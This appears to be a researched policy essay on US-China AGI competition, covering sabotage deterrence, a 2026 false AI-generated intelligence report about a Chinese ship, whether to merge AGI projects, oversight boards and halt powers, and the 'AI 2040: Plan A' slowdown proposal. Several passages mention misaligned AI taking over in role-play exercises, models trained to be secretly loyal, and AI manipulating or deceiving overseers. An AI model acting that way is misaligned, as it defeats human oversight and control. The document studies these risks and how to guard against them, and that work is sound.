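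The threat works differently from mutual assured destruction, which the name recalls. A nuclear power promises to retaliate after an attack, and an attack is hard to miss. A government that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival finishes, based on what its spies believe about research they can't see. Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

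False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that spies would raise the alarm 90% of the time if it was and 10% of the time if it wasn't. The chance of a correct alarm is 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.1, or 9.5%, so about two in three alarms would be false. A government that always responded with sabotage would usually be attacking a country that had done nothing unusual, giving that country good reason to hide its next project better.

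Retaliation may not deter the saboteur either. Mueller points out that a country losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own AI projects to wreck its rival's, as a chess player gives up a rook to take a queen. The American government would also struggle to keep its country's AI open to sabotage to reassure China, because the data centres are numerous and belong mostly to private companies, which are making them more secure. And sabotage may only delay a project that keeps copies of its models elsewhere.

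Supporters can reply that the threat needn't work perfectly. A government that expects a fair chance of sabotage might prefer to negotiate, and a failed training run is far better than a war. This argument is most convincing for a huge project at a few known sites. A small hidden project is less exposed to sabotage, so the threat could push governments towards the projects their rivals would find hardest to assess.

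### When the fear is justified

Governments have also underestimated their rivals. Some American officials expected the Soviet Union to need a decade or more to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years. The Soviet Union also secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Its biological weapons programme, which included the plant at Sverdlovsk, was the largest in history and employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments did not grasp its size until a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989.

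Biological weapons provide the best historical argument against holding back alone. Their history suggests that restraint may achieve very little if the other side can't check it. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union expanded its own programme in the 1970s, at least partly because, as Belfield notes, it assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

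The United States lost little by this, because it could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. A country that gave up AGI might have no comparable fallback if AGI gave its owner a decisive advantage. If a dictatorship or a country less careful about safety went ahead, the rest of the world might be worse off because the first country held back.

But both Soviet programmes were partly responses to the United States. Stalin's scientists began wartime work on a bomb after spies reported on the British and American projects, and he made it an urgent priority after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union was indeed racing by 1946, in a race that the Manhattan Project had helped to start. A secret AGI project might likewise create the rival that its founders feared.

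A government can hold off on racing without giving up if it keeps its researchers and chips ready and spends much more on finding out what its rival is doing. Belfield's main advice is to make sure that there really is a race. The drawback is delay, which matters more when the lead seems short.

### What leaders in Washington and Beijing think

American officials see a close race with China. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that more than 1,300 AI workers had called for the country to slow down. Some people in the Trump administration answered, "What about China?" They believed the United States was about six months ahead and were afraid of losing that lead. The newspaper also describes a dispute about whether restricting chip exports holds China back or just encourages smuggling and Chinese chip development.

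There is much less public evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. China's government described talks with the United States as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). But a government would say that whether it was racing to build AGI, waiting to copy it or not thinking much about it. American officials presumably know more from spying, but they could be wrong, as they were in 1958 when they confidently overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would soon have.

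The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk about the danger of misunderstanding. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, though the summit produced no major breakthrough. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

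Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had said beforehand that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the two leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither country could easily check whether the other was keeping that promise.

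### A false report about a Chinese ship

An incident in the spring of 2026 shows how quickly a false report can lead to military action. During the American war with Iran, an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military prepared to intercept it. CNN revealed the incident in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to the Jerusalem Post's summary of CNN's story, *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, two sources described armed troops getting ready to board and two others said that aircraft were already in the air.

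The military then discovered that a chatbot had generated the report and misidentified the cargo. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command had used the chatbot. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

The sources were anonymous, and "almost started a war" is one person's opinion. China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest. Nobody involved thought that China was about to win an AI race, so this wasn't a scare about AGI. The incident is relevant because officials justify the military's rapid adoption of AI partly by the need to stay ahead of China. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had ordered the military to adopt AI faster and to give some three million staff access to AI models. CNN's sources said that different parts of the government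 were using different tools under different safety standards.

Somebody checked the report in time, but a report that a Chinese laboratory was weeks from superintelligence would be much harder to check, because nobody could send a ship to look. The new incident channel might help after an accident, but its announced terms don't require either government to tell the other how advanced its AI projects are.

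## Would one leading project be safer than several?

A single leading project would probably not be safer than several if it were secret and nobody outside it could stop it. If competition makes developers careless, merging the competitors should make them more careful. But the merged project would be more powerful than any of the companies it replaced, and its government would have reasons to hide the project's work. Merging could therefore create a powerful, secret project that might cause an existential catastrophe.

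### The case for merging

A single American project would have no domestic rivals, and in the 2013 race model fewer teams usually means less risk. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) adds that a merged project could set one limit beyond which all development must stop. Competing companies struggle to keep such limits because the least careful one gains by continuing.

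Fewer projects also means fewer chances for something to go wrong. If five projects each had an independent 10% chance of losing control of their AI, the chance that at least one did would be 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). The benefit of merging would be smaller than in this example, because the companies use similar methods and so their AIs tend to have the same faults.

A merged project might also have more time for safety. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling the country's chips would bring progress forward by about a year. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that going faster at first could make the race with China less intense. A project that is well ahead can pause later without losing its lead, when its AI is between human level and superintelligence and safety work is most valuable.

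Thieves would have fewer targets too, and the government could concentrate its best security staff on protecting one project.

### Why merging could backfire

Forethought expects China to respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal American work. China might also merge its own projects more efficiently than the United States could, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. The American project would probably be more bureaucratic than the companies and might come up with fewer ideas. Even if its lead grew, a government that had created the project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

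The effect on theft is also uncertain, since a single project would be harder to steal from but a more valuable target. If each of five companies has an independent 10% chance of having its model stolen, the chance of at least one theft is about 41%, so merging them reduces the risk only if the merged project's chance is lower than that. Forethought thinks merging would do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and would have an even stronger motive to steal from a single project.

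Competitors also help expose one another's faults by examining rival models, and they publish safety research partly to look more responsible than everyone else. A merged project could keep some of this by running two competing teams, as the American nuclear weapons programme does with Los Alamos and Livermore. But the same leaders could overrule both teams.

Forethought's main worry is that a single project would concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell good models to keep their customers, so the rest of the world gets to use those models, but a single project could keep its best model to itself. If somebody trained that model to be secretly loyal to one person, fewer independent experts would be able to find out. The project would also work more closely with the president, so neither would be much of a check on the other.

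Forethought's best guess is that merging is "probably net bad", though it stresses how uncertain this is. The guess depends partly on its view that misaligned AI has less than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose merging cut that chance by a fifth but raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 3% to 6%. Merging would then add three percentage points of dictatorship risk, while removing two points of misalignment risk if that risk started at 10%, or ten points if it started at 50%. Someone much more worried about misalignment could therefore accept the rest of Forethought's analysis and still want to merge.

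Some arrangements fall between one project and several. A central project could do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models almost as good as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. Or the companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

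### Security before speed

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, argue that a lead is worthless if a rival can steal it. They work for the company Gladstone AI and spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including AI researchers and former intelligence officers. They concluded that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. They therefore argue that a national project should secure existing research before trying to speed it up, and should actively delay China's work.

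There have been public cases of Chinese spying on American technology companies, including that of a Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets. But the claim that China has penetrated every leading company rests largely on anonymous interviews, which outsiders can't check.

Harris and Harris do not think a national project could be hidden from China. Everyone they asked agreed that its energy use would give it away. Spreading it over several sites would not help, because the links between them would be too vulnerable. They want a new data centre with security built in from the start, since much of the equipment in existing data centres comes from China and may contain ways to spy on or sabotage those centres.

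This is a good argument for better security but a weaker one for merging the projects. Harris and Harris want the companies secured even if there is no national project, and Forethought thinks the government could protect several companies or require them to protect themselves. Most of the specialists Harris and Harris consulted doubted that the government could run such a project day to day. They suggest a partnership in which companies build the AI while officials supervise security, control and the chain of command.

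Their hardest problem is that security and oversight conflict. To prevent leaks, only a few people can know the project's secrets, but a small group in control of a superintelligence might abuse it. Harris and Harris borrow some remedies from nuclear weapons controls, such as requiring several people to approve a major decision. They also say nobody should question the AI alone once it becomes highly persuasive. They want overseers to talk directly to researchers, because dozens of people had complained that AI companies' policy teams filter what officials hear.

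### Which safeguards would survive classification?

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no side on whether to merge projects, but asks how the United States could make a merged project less dangerous. The main proposal is a civilian board of technical experts with legal power to stop the project from training a larger model or deploying a new one. Before each major step, the project would have to present a safety case and win a supermajority vote of the board. By contrast, the board that oversees the safety of American nuclear weapons plants can only make recommendations.

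Two other groups would work below the board. Auditors would check whether the project was following its safety rules and whether those rules were adequate. Risk monitors would estimate the chance of a catastrophe before each step but would not help decide how to manage the risk, so they would have less reason to distort their estimates. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a separate office to follow China's progress, because the people building the AI might exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. The American air force had a similar incentive, since it had the most to gain from high estimates of Soviet missiles.

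Any technician could halt a training run by contacting one designated person. That person would not interact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The technician would have to justify the halt in writing within an hour, and the board would rule on serious cases within several more hours.

The power to halt a run would survive classification best, because using it requires no outsiders. But technicians can use it only if they recognise the danger, and if the project keeps its teams apart, they may be told too little, as the workers at Oak Ridge were. Auditors and risk monitors could also work in secret, but no independent expert could check their estimates.

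The board could still exist in a project that the government acknowledged, if its members had security clearances. It would be very hard to set up for a project whose existence was secret. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create the board by law and suggests that the president nominate its members and the Senate confirm them, but Congress normally passes laws and confirms nominees in public.

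Classification would most damage public reporting and whistleblowing. The Defense Department's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and the public sees the report within 60 days, but without any material that could threaten national security, which for an AGI project might be nearly everything of interest. Existing law protects contractors who report that the public faces a "substantial and specific danger," which is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. This would help staff warn officials with clearances, but it would not by itself let staff tell the public.

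Hastings-Woodhouse also accepts that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for AI much more capable than today's. A project that obeyed its board would therefore probably have to stop, perhaps for a long time. A government that feared losing to China might change the rules instead.

### An agreement that slows everyone

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, proposes slowing the race without merging the competing projects. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes its call for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China.

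1. The two governments locate nearly all existing AI chips and take joint control of the supply of new ones.
2. The chips go to data centres that each side can inspect.
3. The governments set a limit on how capable AI may become, and raise it at the same time in both countries.
4. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that matches the best human experts, and use it to work on alignment.
5. They allow superintelligence around 2040, or later if alignment is still unsolved.

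In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes a plan in which each country would regulate its own companies. The companies would have to publish how they train their models, so others could catch up and nobody would have a monopoly. Kokotajlo thinks developers are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the race continues, but he opposes a single project. A merged project would have only as much time for safety as its lead over foreign rivals, whereas an agreement between countries could give everyone years.

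Publishing research would also help anyone who was cheating. *Five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by one of the plan's co-authors, estimates how much a hidden project could learn under three levels of openness.

| What developers reveal | Share of AI progress a hidden project could use | Share of safety-relevant information that reaches the wider world |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all their training code and methods | 38% | 90% |
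| Only findings that isolated auditors may release | 24% | 40% |
| Almost nothing, even through auditors | 7% | 0% |

These are one person's guesses, but they show the choice clearly. The plan favors the first row because a hidden project would have so few chips to use the knowledge on. The co-author still sees about a 20% chance that a hidden project would overtake the others, or come close enough to force them to speed up.

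*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping dangerous advances instead of slowing them, while letting people keep today's safe AI. Plan A argues that an agreement is unlikely to last long enough for this. It estimates about a 50% chance that its own agreement would break down or seriously weaken within ten years. At the same yearly risk, the chance would reach 75% in 20 years and 97% in 50. Plan A therefore proposes using the time for as much alignment research as possible, with help from AI that a full halt would rule out.

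### The odds of Plan A

80,000 Hours reports that the team behind Plan A sees only a 5% to 20% chance that governments will adopt it or something like it, and that Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do. Together, these estimates imply about a 4% to 17% chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid total catastrophe. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports lower estimates of adoption from individual team members, ranging from 3% to 15%.

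The argument for the plan is that the alternatives are worse. The co-author gives a 95% chance of a great future if governments carry out the plan well for ten years, 50% if they only impose a strict limit on compute, and 20% if they do not slow down. The first figure is much higher than the second because it assumes governments would use the time well, which is also the hardest part to achieve.

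Friedman argues that the two governments might never agree on how to share the benefits. The plan's case for Chinese acceptance is that China would gain time to catch up and access to American methods, but those are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. If the agreement preserved the American lead, Beijing might see it as a way to hold China back. Inspectors can check whether a country is complying, but they can't give it a reason to comply. Much of the inspection technology also does not exist yet, and Friedman notes that the plan's own assessment finds important parts of the work behind schedule or not started.

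*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan explains in detail how governments would monitor each other's chips, but has no procedure for deciding how to respond to what they find. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement gives an example in which an Indian company publishes a harmless-looking method that slightly improves its AI, and rivals copy it before regulators notice that it may also make models more deceptive. No single step seems worth a diplomatic crisis. The commenter doubts that such regulators could slow the discovery of new methods by more than half.

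Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. One of his tentative ideas is to make companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, down from about half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. Cotra's square-root rule implies a similar slowdown: cutting research compute to two-fifths would make research about 37% slower. He expects China to catch up only a little, because much of its progress comes from copying American work. Regulating American companies first would be much easier to arrange than a treaty, but it would gain less time.

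### If the agreement broke down

Plan A would let countries keep building data centres, partly so that they would have enough compute for safer but less efficient methods. If the agreement then collapsed, they would have far more chips to race with than when the agreement began. The co-author calls this stock of compute "dry tinder", and accepts that it could easily make things worse than if there had been no slowdown.

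Suppose the leading developer is a year from superintelligence when the agreement starts. By the square-root rule, ten times as much compute would cut the remaining time to under four months, and a hundred times as much to just over one month. If AI did all the research and speed rose in proportion to compute, ten times as much compute would cut it to about five weeks. Progress made during the agreement would shorten these times further.

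The AI Futures Project has run about ten role-playing exercises that began with both countries wanting such an agreement. They ended better on average than exercises without one, but Kokotajlo recalls about two that failed in this way. In those, the players limited compute without requiring openness and made little progress on alignment. A new American administration then lifted the limits, developers raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. The exercises show how an agreement could fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often that would happen.

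The plan's remedy is to let each country destroy the other's new data centres if the agreement collapses. The chips in these centres could stop working unless the rival kept sending a code. The United States could also build its new centres in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada, so each country's centres would be within easy reach of the other country. The owners would probably wreck their own chips before letting a rival seize them. The hope is that this would return both sides to roughly where they started without a war.

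Friedman thinks this could cause the crisis it is meant to contain. A country that expected to lose its data centres might strike first, or react to a false alarm. Unlike missile submarines, these data centres would be designed to be easy to destroy. Canada and Mongolia might also not want to host them, although Kokotajlo says other countries could take their place.

The commenter who gave the example of the Indian company proposes destroying many existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make new ones. Rebuilding might take 10 to 20 years, so the end of an agreement would be much less dangerous. The authors reply that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but they have doubts because of secret projects. In a world with almost no AI chips, a government that had hidden 100,000 could slowly improve its methods for years, with no open project staying ahead of it.
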